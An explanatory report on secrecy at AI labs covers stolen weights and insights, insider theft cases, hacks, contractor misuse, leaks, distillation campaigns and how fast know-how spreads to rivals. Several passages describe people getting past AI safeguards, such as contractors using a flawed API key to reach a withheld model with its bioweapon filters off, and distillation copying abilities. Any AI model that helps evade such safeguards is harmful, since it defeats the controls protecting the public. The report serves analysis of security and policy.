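# Keeping secrets at AI labs: theft, speed and the choice of how much risk to take

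## What AI companies keep secret, and why it matters

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build large computer models that write text and software, answer questions and carry out long tasks with little help. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. Building one takes skilled staff, billions of dollars and vast numbers of specialised chips. Like makers of drugs or jet engines, the companies keep much of what they learn secret. Competitors want these secrets for commercial reasons, and governments want them because a model that is good at programming and science is also useful for espionage and weapons research.

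The most obvious secret is the finished model's weights, a very long list of numbers. The company produces them by running huge quantities of text and other material through the model and adjusting the numbers slightly each time to improve its answers. The weights fit in a file, and anyone with that file and enough computers can run the model. They can also run it without the developer's restrictions, as Zougkalas (2026) points out in *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic*. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models secret, so customers can send Claude questions and receive answers but never see the file. This secrecy is a choice, since other developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Anthropic grants in its statement of position on models with published weights that they widen access, strengthen competition for some uses and give customers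 more control.

An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) sort insights by the stage at which they are used. Some concern training, such as the transformer, which is the network design behind today's language models, and the discovery that developers had been making their models too large and giving them too little data for the computing power they used. Others apply to a model that already exists, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains it towards the ones they prefer. Still others make a finished model faster to run, such as speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts the text and a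 large one checks it. These examples are all public now, because outsiders cannot name insights that are still secret.

Much of the data from which a model learns comes from the open internet, but a company may also hold problems that it paid specialists to write and solve, or examples that it generated with an earlier model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues exclude raw data from their definition of an insight but include the methods of selecting and cleaning it. This distinction is sensible but not sharp, since anyone who has a cleaned dataset can infer a good deal about how it was cleaned.

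Companies also hide their plans, such as the date of a launch, the size of the next training run or the line of research they have given up. In a 2019 discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Has government or industry had greater past success*, one contributor distinguished these "strategic secrets" from "external secrets", which are facts about the world. Plans are easier to protect because their owner can bluff, and outsiders have little to check a false plan against. Bluffing about facts is harder. If a country spreads false figures for the maximum altitude of its new spy plane, an enemy may be able to rule some of them out from the shape of the wings. Most algorithmic insights are external secrets, so a rival who hears three rumours about a training trick can try all three on small models.

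Sometimes the secret is that something works at all. Before 1945 many physicists, Allied and German, thought an atomic bomb was impossible or too expensive to attempt in wartime, and the first explosion showed everyone that it could be done. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are a milder case. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the concept as one that outsiders easily notice and reverse-engineer. A company can hardly sell a reasoning model while hiding that it exists, and a rival who knows that a method exists can spend money looking for it with much less fear of a dead end.

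### Stolen weights and stolen insights

A thief who obtains a frontier model's weights can use the model as soon as they have computers to run it on. They need no research programme, and can adapt the model to new purposes with a little more training. But they have only that one model, which becomes outdated when the developer releases a better one.

A stolen insight improves every model that the recipient trains from then on, though it doesn't provide a model itself. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of RLHF. Someone who had obtained it before publication could have made any language model they could train far more usable, and the advantage would have carried over into each later generation. To show the combined value of insights, they cite a measurement showing that the computing needed for language models to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months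 from 2012 to 2023. At that pace, a year of progress in technique cuts the computing needed to roughly a third. A company that is a year behind in technique but otherwise equal would need about three times the front-runner's computing to build an equally good model. Stealing the whole year's insights would erase the difference, though real thefts are unlikely to be so complete.

The recipient must also be able to use what they have. A training recipe is worth little to someone without chips, data and engineers, unless they can sell it to a better-equipped buyer. Even the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose success seemed to come from technique, had a lot of equipment. Its V3 and R1 models rivalled leading American ones on several tests, and it reported spending only $5.6 million on computing for V3's final training run. That figure left out earlier research and experiments, and analysts put the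 company's total investment in servers at around $1.6 billion. So a criminal group with rented machines has more use for a model's weights, while a well-funded rival laboratory may gain more from an insight.

Guarding insights also differs from guarding weights. A developer can keep weights on a few servers and forbid copies on laptops, whereas insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Some of what staff know is tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to pass on in writing. Someone who steals documents won't get it, but a rival who hires the engineer will. Participants in the workshop that RAND held for its study thought that even an idea as important as the transformer's central mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call. Weights and insights also overlap, because someone who has the weights can work out some of the methods used to produce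 them.

### How a secret gets out

Theft means that someone knowingly takes a secret against its owner's will, as when a hacker copies files from a server or an intelligence service recruits an employee. Leakage is the spread of secrets without theft. It happens when a researcher explains too much in a conference talk or over drinks, or changes jobs and uses the same skills at the new company.

A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities through the product its developer sells, without obtaining the weights or the recipe. The method, called distillation, is to send the stronger model a great many questions and train a weaker model on the answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without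 permission, in over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The count is Anthropic's own, about competitors, and the number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much the laboratories' models gained.

American officials have also made this accusation, often calling it theft. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports a warning from the White House adviser Michael Kratsios, who added that such copying can remove a model's guardrails. In September 2026 the signals-intelligence agency NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory. According to the security news site CyberScoop, the agencies described distillation as the core of the Chinese companies' strategy for developing AI. In May, Uren (2026) had doubted in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that the government's plan to stop distillation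 would frighten Chinese labs much.

No security measure can stop rivals from discovering an insight independently. Rival researchers work on the same problems with similar tools, so some of them eventually have the same idea. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore treat an insight's "shelf life" as part of its value. They think some insights give an advantage for only weeks, while others might give one for years.

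These routes need different remedies. Securing servers doesn't stop researchers from talking, and neither secure servers nor discreet researchers can stop a customer from saving the model's answers. When a rival releases a model with abilities that only the front-runner had before, outsiders can't tell from the release alone whether the rival stole, overheard, distilled or invented what it needed, and it may well have done several of these.

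### What a lead is for

A lead is the time a rival would need to catch up to where the front-runner is now. Anthropic estimated its own lead in 2026. In April it announced a model called Claude Mythos but withheld it from the public. According to Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, this was the first time the company had publicly judged a model too risky to release. In June it extended its restricted Glasswing programme to about 150 more organisations in sectors such as power, water and health care, according to *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). It also estimated that many other companies might have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without similar safeguards. If the estimate was right, the organisations had that long to prepare.

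*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a 2017 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the general argument. Suppose that once a very advanced AI is fully functional, designing and testing a way to control it takes another six months. A developer with a year's lead can stop to do that work, but one whose rivals are a few weeks behind would lose first place by stopping, perhaps to someone less careful. If secrecy lengthens leads, it makes that pause possible, though a company could instead use the six months to get further ahead.

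One drawback of secrecy is that it slows research, because researchers who cannot see one another's results duplicate work. This also happens inside a company that compartmentalises, dividing work so that each person knows only what they need for their own task. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security and productivity to conflict more over insights than over weights, since people share insights in conversation and protecting them means restricting what people can discuss. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, summarises press reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or below the third of RAND's five levels of protection, and that stronger measures could slow their development of models. Someone who wants AI to arrive later might welcome that delay if rivals slow down too. If rivals do not, the front-runner's precautions reduce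 the lead they are meant to protect.

Secrecy can also leave errors uncorrected. Bostrom observes that developers can more easily fool themselves about a system's safety than about its abilities, because they get more objective feedback on what it can do. Outside experts, who do not share the team's assumptions, can correct this bias, but only if the team lets them examine its work.

Openness means sharing results, methods, models or plans with outsiders, and a company can share some of these and not others. Bostrom favours openness about safety techniques even where he worries about it for source code. Selective sharing does not always resolve the dilemma, though, because some safety techniques also improve products. RLHF made language models better behaved and also much more useful, so a company that had shared it for the sake of safety would have given its rivals a better product.

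AI labs also choose how much risk to take. A useful concept here is variance, which is how widely the possible outcomes of a choice are spread around their average. For example, a traveller can take either of two roads to the airport. The back road always takes 50 minutes. The motorway takes 30 minutes on half of all days and 70 on the other half, so it also averages 50. Which road is better depends on how much time the traveller has. If the gate closes in an hour, the back road is better because the traveller is sure to catch the flight. If it closes in 40 minutes, the motorway is better because it gives the traveller an even chance, while the back road is always too slow.

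Secrecy may widen the spread of outcomes from AI. Bostrom expects sharing to even out developers' abilities, and thinks breakthroughs in closed development are more likely to depend on luck and to stay with one developer. If one secretive group gets far ahead, things could turn out much better or much worse than they would among evenly matched rivals, depending on who the group is and whether it notices its own mistakes. Whether this is a reason for or against secrecy depends on how well things are likely to go if developers share their work.

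### Where the questions came from

When Bostrom wrote, most leading AI developers published their research freely. He asked how even more openness would affect the speed of progress, competition between developers, and safety, and he called his conclusions tentative. He mostly assumed that developers could keep secrets if they wanted to.

The 2019 LessWrong discussion took up that assumption. The forum's staff had asked researchers which open questions they wanted answered, and Ryan Carey asked whether government or industry had the better record of keeping really powerful technological secrets. An institute offered government money for confidential safety research, some of which might also make AI more capable, needs to know whether the results are more likely to leak from a government project or from a company.

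Most of the answers in *Has government or industry had greater past success* leaned towards government, chiefly because a state can imprison people who give secrets away, whereas a company can usually only sue. But one contributor was so pessimistic about computer security that they thought any group of more than a hundred people probably could not keep digital information secret at all. The contributor who made the longest case for government was no more than 80 per cent confident in it, because hard data were lacking.

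## Reported thefts and leaks at AI companies

Outsiders learn about thefts and leaks at AI companies from court cases, press reports and the companies' own statements. The incidents differ mainly in how the material got out: employees took it, hackers broke in, someone misused a supplier's access, or the company published it by mistake.

### Employees

The fullest account concerns Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, because his case went to trial. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential documents to a personal account, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. The documents described the equipment Google uses to train and run large models, including its own chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together as one supercomputer. During the same period,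 Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then began founding his own company in China. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

Google took about nineteen months to discover the copying. According to the indictment of March 2024, the company questioned Ding in early December 2023 about some recent uploads, and he said he had deleted the files. At the end of that month, Google learned that he had presented himself as the head of his own company at an investor event in Beijing. It searched its records only after that, and found the earlier uploads. By then Ding had downloaded the stolen documents to his own computer and resigned.

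The authorities arrested Ding in March 2024 on four counts of stealing trade secrets, as Tucker (2024) reported in *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*. Prosecutors later raised the charges to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, a more serious crime that requires the thief to know or intend that a foreign government will benefit. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on all fourteen. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions and upheld the others, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the state or that Ding meant to give it secrets. The judge said that by late 2023 Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google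 engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one year in prison minus a day, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on his company, the Beijing start-up investor MiraclePlus and three affiliated partnerships (China Money Network, *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*, 2026). The law behind the sanctions covers foreigners who take part in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, so the department did not need to show the link to the Chinese government that the judge had found unproven.

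It is much less clear what anyone gained from the theft. Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*. A defense lawyer has an interest in saying so, but a theft conviction does not require that anyone used the files. The trial established that the documents left Google's control, but not that any Chinese company built a better chip or model because of them.

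A more recent case involves recorded conversations rather than documents. In October 2026 prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, with hiding a recording device behind a television in a conference room at the company's San Francisco headquarters. Executives often used the room for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). The device was discovered on 30 September. Prosecutors say Alfozan's computer held dozens of recordings of conversations at OpenAI from throughout September, many of which may include trade secrets, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

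FBI agents arrested Alfozan on 9 October, three days before he was due to fly to Saudi Arabia on a one-way ticket. Prosecutors also cited messages in which a member of the Saudi royal family urged him to join an AI initiative there. But in November Judge Alex Tse released him on a $1 million bond, saying "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January 2027, and no court has yet tested the accusations at trial.

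OpenAI fired Alfozan and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. This is only partly reassuring, because a recorder in an executive meeting room picks up plans, results and opinions about what is working. These are valuable to a competitor and may not exist in any file.

Companies also sue over staff who leave for a competitor. Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer in August 2025, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its chatbot Grok while preparing to join OpenAI. The following month it sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI's staff to obtain secrets. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint against OpenAI because xAI's allegations mostly concerned the departing employees rather than OpenAI's own conduct. She allowed xAI to file an amended version.

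The ruling shows why such suits are difficult. A company can search its own systems for signs that an employee copied files, but it needs a court's help to search the new employer's systems, and it has to allege something specific before it gets that help. If the employee brings only tacit knowledge, there may be no copying to find, and there is usually no offence. Lawsuits therefore reveal people who took files but miss most of the knowledge that staff take to new employers.

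### Hackers

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The public learned of the breach only in July 2024, when the New York Times reported it, citing two unnamed people familiar with the incident.

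OpenAI's executives had told the staff and the board about the intrusion in April 2023, about fifteen months before the article. They decided not to announce it publicly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not inform the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. The newspaper did not explain how OpenAI had discovered the intrusion or how long it had lasted.

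Some employees worried that a state such as China could do the same. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, wrote to OpenAI's board that the company was not doing enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in 2024, saying he had leaked information. Aschenbrenner said he was fired partly because of his warning about security, which OpenAI denied.

The OpenAI intrusion was minor in terms of customer data, but it may have been the most serious hack in the public record in terms of algorithmic insights, because the hacker got into a forum where researchers discuss their methods. OpenAI has not disclosed which conversations the hacker read or whether anyone capable of using them saw them, and the severity depends on both.

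### Suppliers

AI developers pay outside firms to find people who write, compare and grade answers for training. They need access to models, sometimes before release. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a few contractors at its data-labelling vendors had abused this access, as The Next Web reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key (a code that lets software send requests to a model) and used models outside their assigned work.

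The models accessed improperly included Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public as too risky. It was running without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. The improper access stayed open for several weeks, and included Mythos for roughly two of them. Anthropic learned of it in April through an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. The company reported that nobody had taken model weights, reached customer data or breached its core networks.

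The contractors lost the use of Mythos as soon as Anthropic closed their access, whereas someone with a copy of the weights could have kept using it. The incident still defeated the purpose of withholding Mythos, which was to control who could use it.

Press reports from the same month describe a similar case, in which members of an online forum had been using Mythos since its limited launch, according to a source who supported the claim with screenshots and a live demonstration. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that they got in with the login of a member who worked for a contractor evaluating Anthropic's models. They found the model using information from a data breach at Mercor, a start-up that recruits specialists to produce training data. The source said the group had not used Mythos for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity went beyond the contractor's environment.

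The incident reported in the press may be the one Anthropic disclosed, since the month, the model and the involvement of vendors all match. But the disclosure describes contractors who exploited a flaw to get a key, while the press described a wider group using one contractor's login, so these could be two separate failures.

The breach at Mercor shows how an attack on a supplier can affect several AI companies at once. Mercor recruited experts to write training problems for a number of leading developers, so it knew what those clients wanted their models to learn. WIRED reported in April 2026 that one client, Meta, had paused its work with the start-up while it investigated. A rival could learn something about a client's methods from records of these projects, without access to the client's own computers.

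### Mistakes

Some companies have exposed their own secrets. In March 2026, Fortune reported that Anthropic had left nearly 3,000 unpublished files publicly accessible. They included a draft announcement of its Mythos model, which revealed the model and Anthropic's concerns about it before the company intended to disclose either. Anthropic blamed human error in setting up its publishing system and removed public access after Fortune contacted it.

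Days later, Anthropic released a version of Claude Code, its programming assistant, with a file that let outsiders reconstruct about half a million lines of the product's source code. An outside researcher noticed within hours and posted about it. Anthropic said that a packaging mistake had caused the leak and that it had exposed no customer data. The company asked websites to remove the code, but many people had already copied it.

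The leaked code was for the program that surrounds the model, giving it tasks and tools and carrying out its commands. It did not contain the weights, but it showed competitors how Anthropic had solved a range of practical problems and which features it had not yet announced. Unlike the leak of the contractors' key, this one cannot be reversed.

In July 2020, Microsoft researchers published a link for downloading AI models that also gave access to 38 terabytes of private files. The files included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords and more than 30,000 internal messages. The security company Wiz found the error nearly three years later, in June 2023, and told Microsoft, which disabled the link within two days. Microsoft said the link had exposed no customer data.

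In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet. It held more than a million log entries, including users' conversations with the chatbot and secret keys for the company's systems. Wiz had checked DeepSeek's security because the company had just become famous, and found the database within minutes. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz got in touch. It is not known whether anyone malicious had found it earlier.

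### Missing weights

None of these incidents is a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights from its developer. OpenAI said it had no indication of such a theft in the recording case, and Anthropic ruled it out in the contractors' case. The 2023 hacker did not reach the systems that held OpenAI's models, and Ding's convictions concerned computing infrastructure.

Weights have leaked, but from outsiders the developer had shared them with. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers. About a week later someone posted a link to them on the message board 4chan, and anyone could download them. Meta asked websites to take copies down, with little effect. Two American senators wrote to the company to criticise the release, but in July Meta itself published the weights of the next version.

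The French company Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024, when an unfamiliar model that performed suspiciously well appeared online. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of one of Mistral's older models. Neither Meta's model nor Mistral's was the most capable of its time, and both companies had already shared the files with outsiders before they leaked.

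Both leaks became known within days because the people responsible wanted others to have the files. A rival company or an intelligence service would want to keep stolen weights to itself, and could run them on its own computers without the developer or the public seeing anything unusual.

### What the incidents are evidence of

Each case proves that a particular way of getting secrets out works, and several show that it takes little skill. Ding was one employee with ordinary access. Judge Chhabria called his theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but Google, which has one of the world's largest security teams, missed most of it for more than a year and a half. A determined professional who took more care could presumably go undetected for longer, so the case is better evidence of such a thief's chances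 than a count of incidents would be.

The number of known cases is only a minimum for the number of thefts, because a theft becomes public only if someone notices it and someone then discloses it. If companies noticed one theft in five and half of those became public, ten thefts would produce one public case on average. Nobody knows the true fractions, so the total can't be reliably estimated from the public count.

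Companies often fail to notice thefts and leaks because they are not looking in the right place. Google learned the extent of Ding's copying after hearing about an investor event, Anthropic learned of the contractors' key from a tip, and Microsoft and DeepSeek learned of their leaks from Wiz. In each case the company depended on something visible from outside, and a competent spy would avoid visible acts such as pitching to investors or boasting on a forum.

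Anthropic has been unusually frank about one such blind spot. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting switched off its biological-weapons filters for about 50,000 people on the platforms it used to collect human feedback. It also stopped the company from logging the conversations that the filters would have flagged. Anthropic's first risk report, published while the gap was open, did not cover those platforms. When the company later searched the conversations, it found no clearly concerning misuse but, as The Next Web reported, concluded there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". This was a failure of safeguards rather than a theft, but Anthropic could overlook a copied document just as it overlooked these 133 million exchanges for eleven months.

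Even a company that notices a theft may have reasons to keep quiet. An announcement can worry customers and investors, help other attackers and invite questions about security. Laws on reporting breaches have mostly covered personal data, which a stolen training method doesn't contain. OpenAI kept quiet about the intrusion into its forum for similar reasons. The public would probably still not know about it if two people had not spoken to a journalist.

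Reported incidents are also a poor guide to how secrets most often get out. Many involve mistakes because anything published on the internet is easy to see, and many involve employees because prosecutors can arrest them. A foreign hacker who never enters the country may never face a court case. The cluster of incidents in 2026 doesn't prove that theft is increasing, either. An increase would be unsurprising because the companies have become much more valuable targets, but they also employ more people, publish more about their failures and receive far more attention from journalists and the FBI.

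The record understates the number of thefts, but it may overstate the role of governments in those that become public. American prosecutors presented Ding's crime as espionage for China, but a judge found the evidence insufficient. They also raised the possibility of Saudi involvement in the OpenAI case, but so far have not persuaded the judge. In *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (2026), the lawyers Adams and Brown note that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof that the theft was meant for a foreign state. Since clumsy thieves are the ones who get caught, courts could confirm very little state espionage whether it was rare or common.

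The more likely a weight theft is to become public, the more reassuring it is that none has been confirmed. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that someone stole a particular developer's weights last year. If such a theft had a 10 per cent chance of becoming public by now, hearing nothing should lower the estimate only to about 28 per cent. If the chance of exposure were 90 per cent, hearing nothing should lower it to about 4 per cent. The second calculation fits a thief who publishes the weights, like the one who posted LLaMA on 4chan, so it is reasonable to believe that nobody has put the weights of Claude Mythos on a public website. The first is closer to the case of an intelligence service that wants to keep its copy secret.

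## How quickly AI know-how reaches rivals

A company cannot count thefts that it never notices, but researchers can measure how long an advantage lasts. The diffusion lag is the time between when one organisation first has a capability or idea and when others do. It reflects every way others acquire it, including theft and independent discovery.

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published the first systematic study of how fast technological information leaked to rivals, using data from 100 American firms. Rivals learned of a firm's development decisions within 12 to 18 months on average, and details of how a new product or process worked generally leaked within about a year.

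These figures come from the firms' own reports, and a firm can easily misjudge what its competitors know. They also measure only how long rivals took to learn about a product, and rivals would still need time and money to make their own. Even so, the leaks were fast for the industries of the time. Rivals would typically have known about a three-year development project before it was half finished.

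AI companies work on shorter schedules. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, with at least four other versions in between. If a method first used in GPT-5 took a year to leak, it would have stayed secret through all of those releases.

### The gap between closed and open-weight models

For AI, researchers mostly compare released models. They measure how long open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, take to match the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights secret. Chinese companies now make most of the leading open-weight models, so this lag is also a rough measure of how far China is behind. It is rough because some Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, are closed.

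In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Its index combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions and tasks) into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the highest-scoring open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than it. The gap for that day was the time since that date.

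Epoch's test of "significantly" favours the open models. Benchmark scores are noisy, so Epoch recalculated the index many times from randomly redrawn sets of results. If an open model beat a closed one in at least 5 per cent of these runs, Epoch treated it as having caught up, even though it was probably still somewhat worse. When Epoch required the open model's score itself to be higher than the closed model's, the average gap grew to six months.

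The size of the gap also depends on the starting date. Epoch counts from the last day closed models were still at the open model's level, not from the day they first reached it. On its index, GPT-5 scores 150.0 and Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 151.6. Counting from GPT-5's release to Kimi K2.6's gives a gap of more than eight months.

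*How far behind are open models?*, a forum post, measures the months between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each score level on a benchmark. It leaves out levels that no open model has reached yet. This is hard to avoid, but it shortens the average lag because longer lags are more likely to be left out.

Most estimates for 2026 put the lag between three and eight months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched GPT-5.4 on one index when GPT-5.4 was 3.4 months old. The forecasting company FutureSearch cites an evaluation by CAISI, the American government's testing centre, that put DeepSeek's V4 Pro eight months behind on less public tests. In testimony to a committee of the House of Representatives, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute cited an Epoch estimate that Chinese models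 had been seven months behind on average since 2023.

The lag also depends on the task. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested GLM-5.2 on hacking. AISI found that it did about as well on narrow tasks as a Claude model released four months before it, but on longer exercises it matched one released seven months before it. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the newer GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind in hacking, and open-weight models are about seven months behind in working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture.

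A test on real work had a similar result. *Archi* (2026) describes an AI assistant for the staff who run CMS, a particle-physics experiment at CERN. The assistant's answers were as good with an open-weight Qwen model as with GPT-5.3, which had come out about four months before, but not as good as with GPT-5.5.

It is unclear whether the gap is shrinking. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by Epoch of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, which would suggest that the gap has since shrunk a lot. AISI also found a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking for earlier open-weight models. But Epoch's index puts the average gap at only three months from January 2023 to October 2025, slightly less than in 2026.

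Epoch gives two reasons its estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public tests. The leading companies also don't always release their best models, so the true frontier may be further ahead. Open models may lag even more in practical usefulness. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used DeepSeek's R1, which drew wide attention in January 2025, for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do much of what customers pay Anthropic for.

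All these lags measure how long ago the front-runner was where its rival is now, whereas a lead is how long the rival will take to reach the front-runner's current level. When GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 with 51 points on yaroslavvb's index, Claude Fable 5 already had 60. If rivals keep up the same pace, lag and lead will be about equal. A six-month pause to make a system safe, as in Bostrom's example, would then use up most or all of the front-runner's lead.

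### GPT-3 and o1

OpenAI's May 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, design and sources of training text, but OpenAI did not release the weights. Competitors knew most of the method from the start, so the time they took to copy it shows how long copying can take when secrecy is only a minor obstacle.

In May 2021 the South Korean company Naver announced a Korean-language model similar in size to GPT-3, and the Israeli company AI21 Labs released an English one that August. In May 2022 Meta offered researchers OPT-175B, a replication of GPT-3 with the same number of weights, and published its engineers' log of the crashes and restarts during training. EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out in 2020 to reproduce GPT-3, had by then built a model about a ninth as large. These groups mainly needed computing power and people who could keep a huge training run going.

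DeepMind was faster than any of them. In November and December 2020 it trained Gopher, a model larger than GPT-3 and better on most tests, but it did not announce the model until a year later. DeepMind was therefore about seven months behind OpenAI, though the announcement dates suggest about nineteen. Release dates can overstate a lag as well as understate it.

OpenAI was much more secretive about o1, its first reasoning model, which it previewed on 12 September 2024. It disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results, and that the model improved when it had longer to think. It did not publish the training recipe, and it showed users only summaries of the model's reasoning. DeepSeek still previewed a reasoning model about ten weeks later. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, with the weights and a paper explaining how it had trained the model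 by giving it problems whose answers a computer can check and rewarding it for getting them right. On the same day, Moonshot announced a model trained in a similar way.

The lag from o1's preview to R1 was about four months. But on Epoch's index, R1 did not clearly match o1 until an improved version came out in May 2025. That version scores 142.2 and the full version of o1, released in December 2024, scores 142.8, a difference well within the margin of error. By this measure, the lag was nearly six months from o1's full release, or more than eight from its preview.

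Rivals thus reproduced o1's secret method faster than most of them had reproduced GPT-3's published one. Reproducing GPT-3 required a new and expensive training run, while a company that already had a good language model could turn it into a reasoning model with comparatively little extra computing. OpenAI had also shown rivals that such training worked by launching o1.

### What a product's answers give away

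DeepSeek may also have learned from OpenAI's models by distillation, which means training its own model on their answers. When a model answers a hard physics question, the customer gets a worked example that shows which facts matter, what order to use them in and how to explain the result. A developer needs huge numbers of such examples to train a model, and would otherwise have to pay specialists to write them. If a specialist charges $50 for a solution and a model's answer costs five cents, a million examples cost $50,000 instead of $50 million.

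A developer cannot fully prevent distillation, because answers that are useful to customers are also useful to competitors, but it can hide the model's detailed reasoning, limit how much each customer asks and close suspicious accounts. Distillation also teaches the copier only the abilities that its questions draw out. A company can still distill to catch up and then do its own research. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in September 2026 that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" by distilling, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). That would be true of a company that did nothing else.

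The figures on unauthorised distillation come from the companies that complain of it. Google counted about 100,000 queries aimed at its Gemini models, according to Uren. In February 2026 Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges with Claude, and attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, therefore accounted for only about one per cent of the traffic Anthropic reported. Either a small number of well-chosen questions can help a rival a great deal, or DeepSeek's success owed little to Claude.

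In a June letter to the Senate, Anthropic accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to distill its models, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026). Anthropic called it the largest such campaign it knew of and argued that distillation could help China match the abilities of Mythos, a model Anthropic had withheld. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported the accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026).

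### The September 2026 warning

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, FBI and CISA backed the companies in a joint advisory. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and listed the American models from which each had allegedly extracted abilities since late 2024. They wrote that DeepSeek had run organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok, and that its widely quoted $5.6 million training cost left out the cost of the data it gained this way. They accused Alibaba of using Claude and GPT-5 to improve its Qwen models, and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens, or fragments of words, from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that the agencies were cautious about the Chinese state's role. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker charge than saying the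 government directed them.

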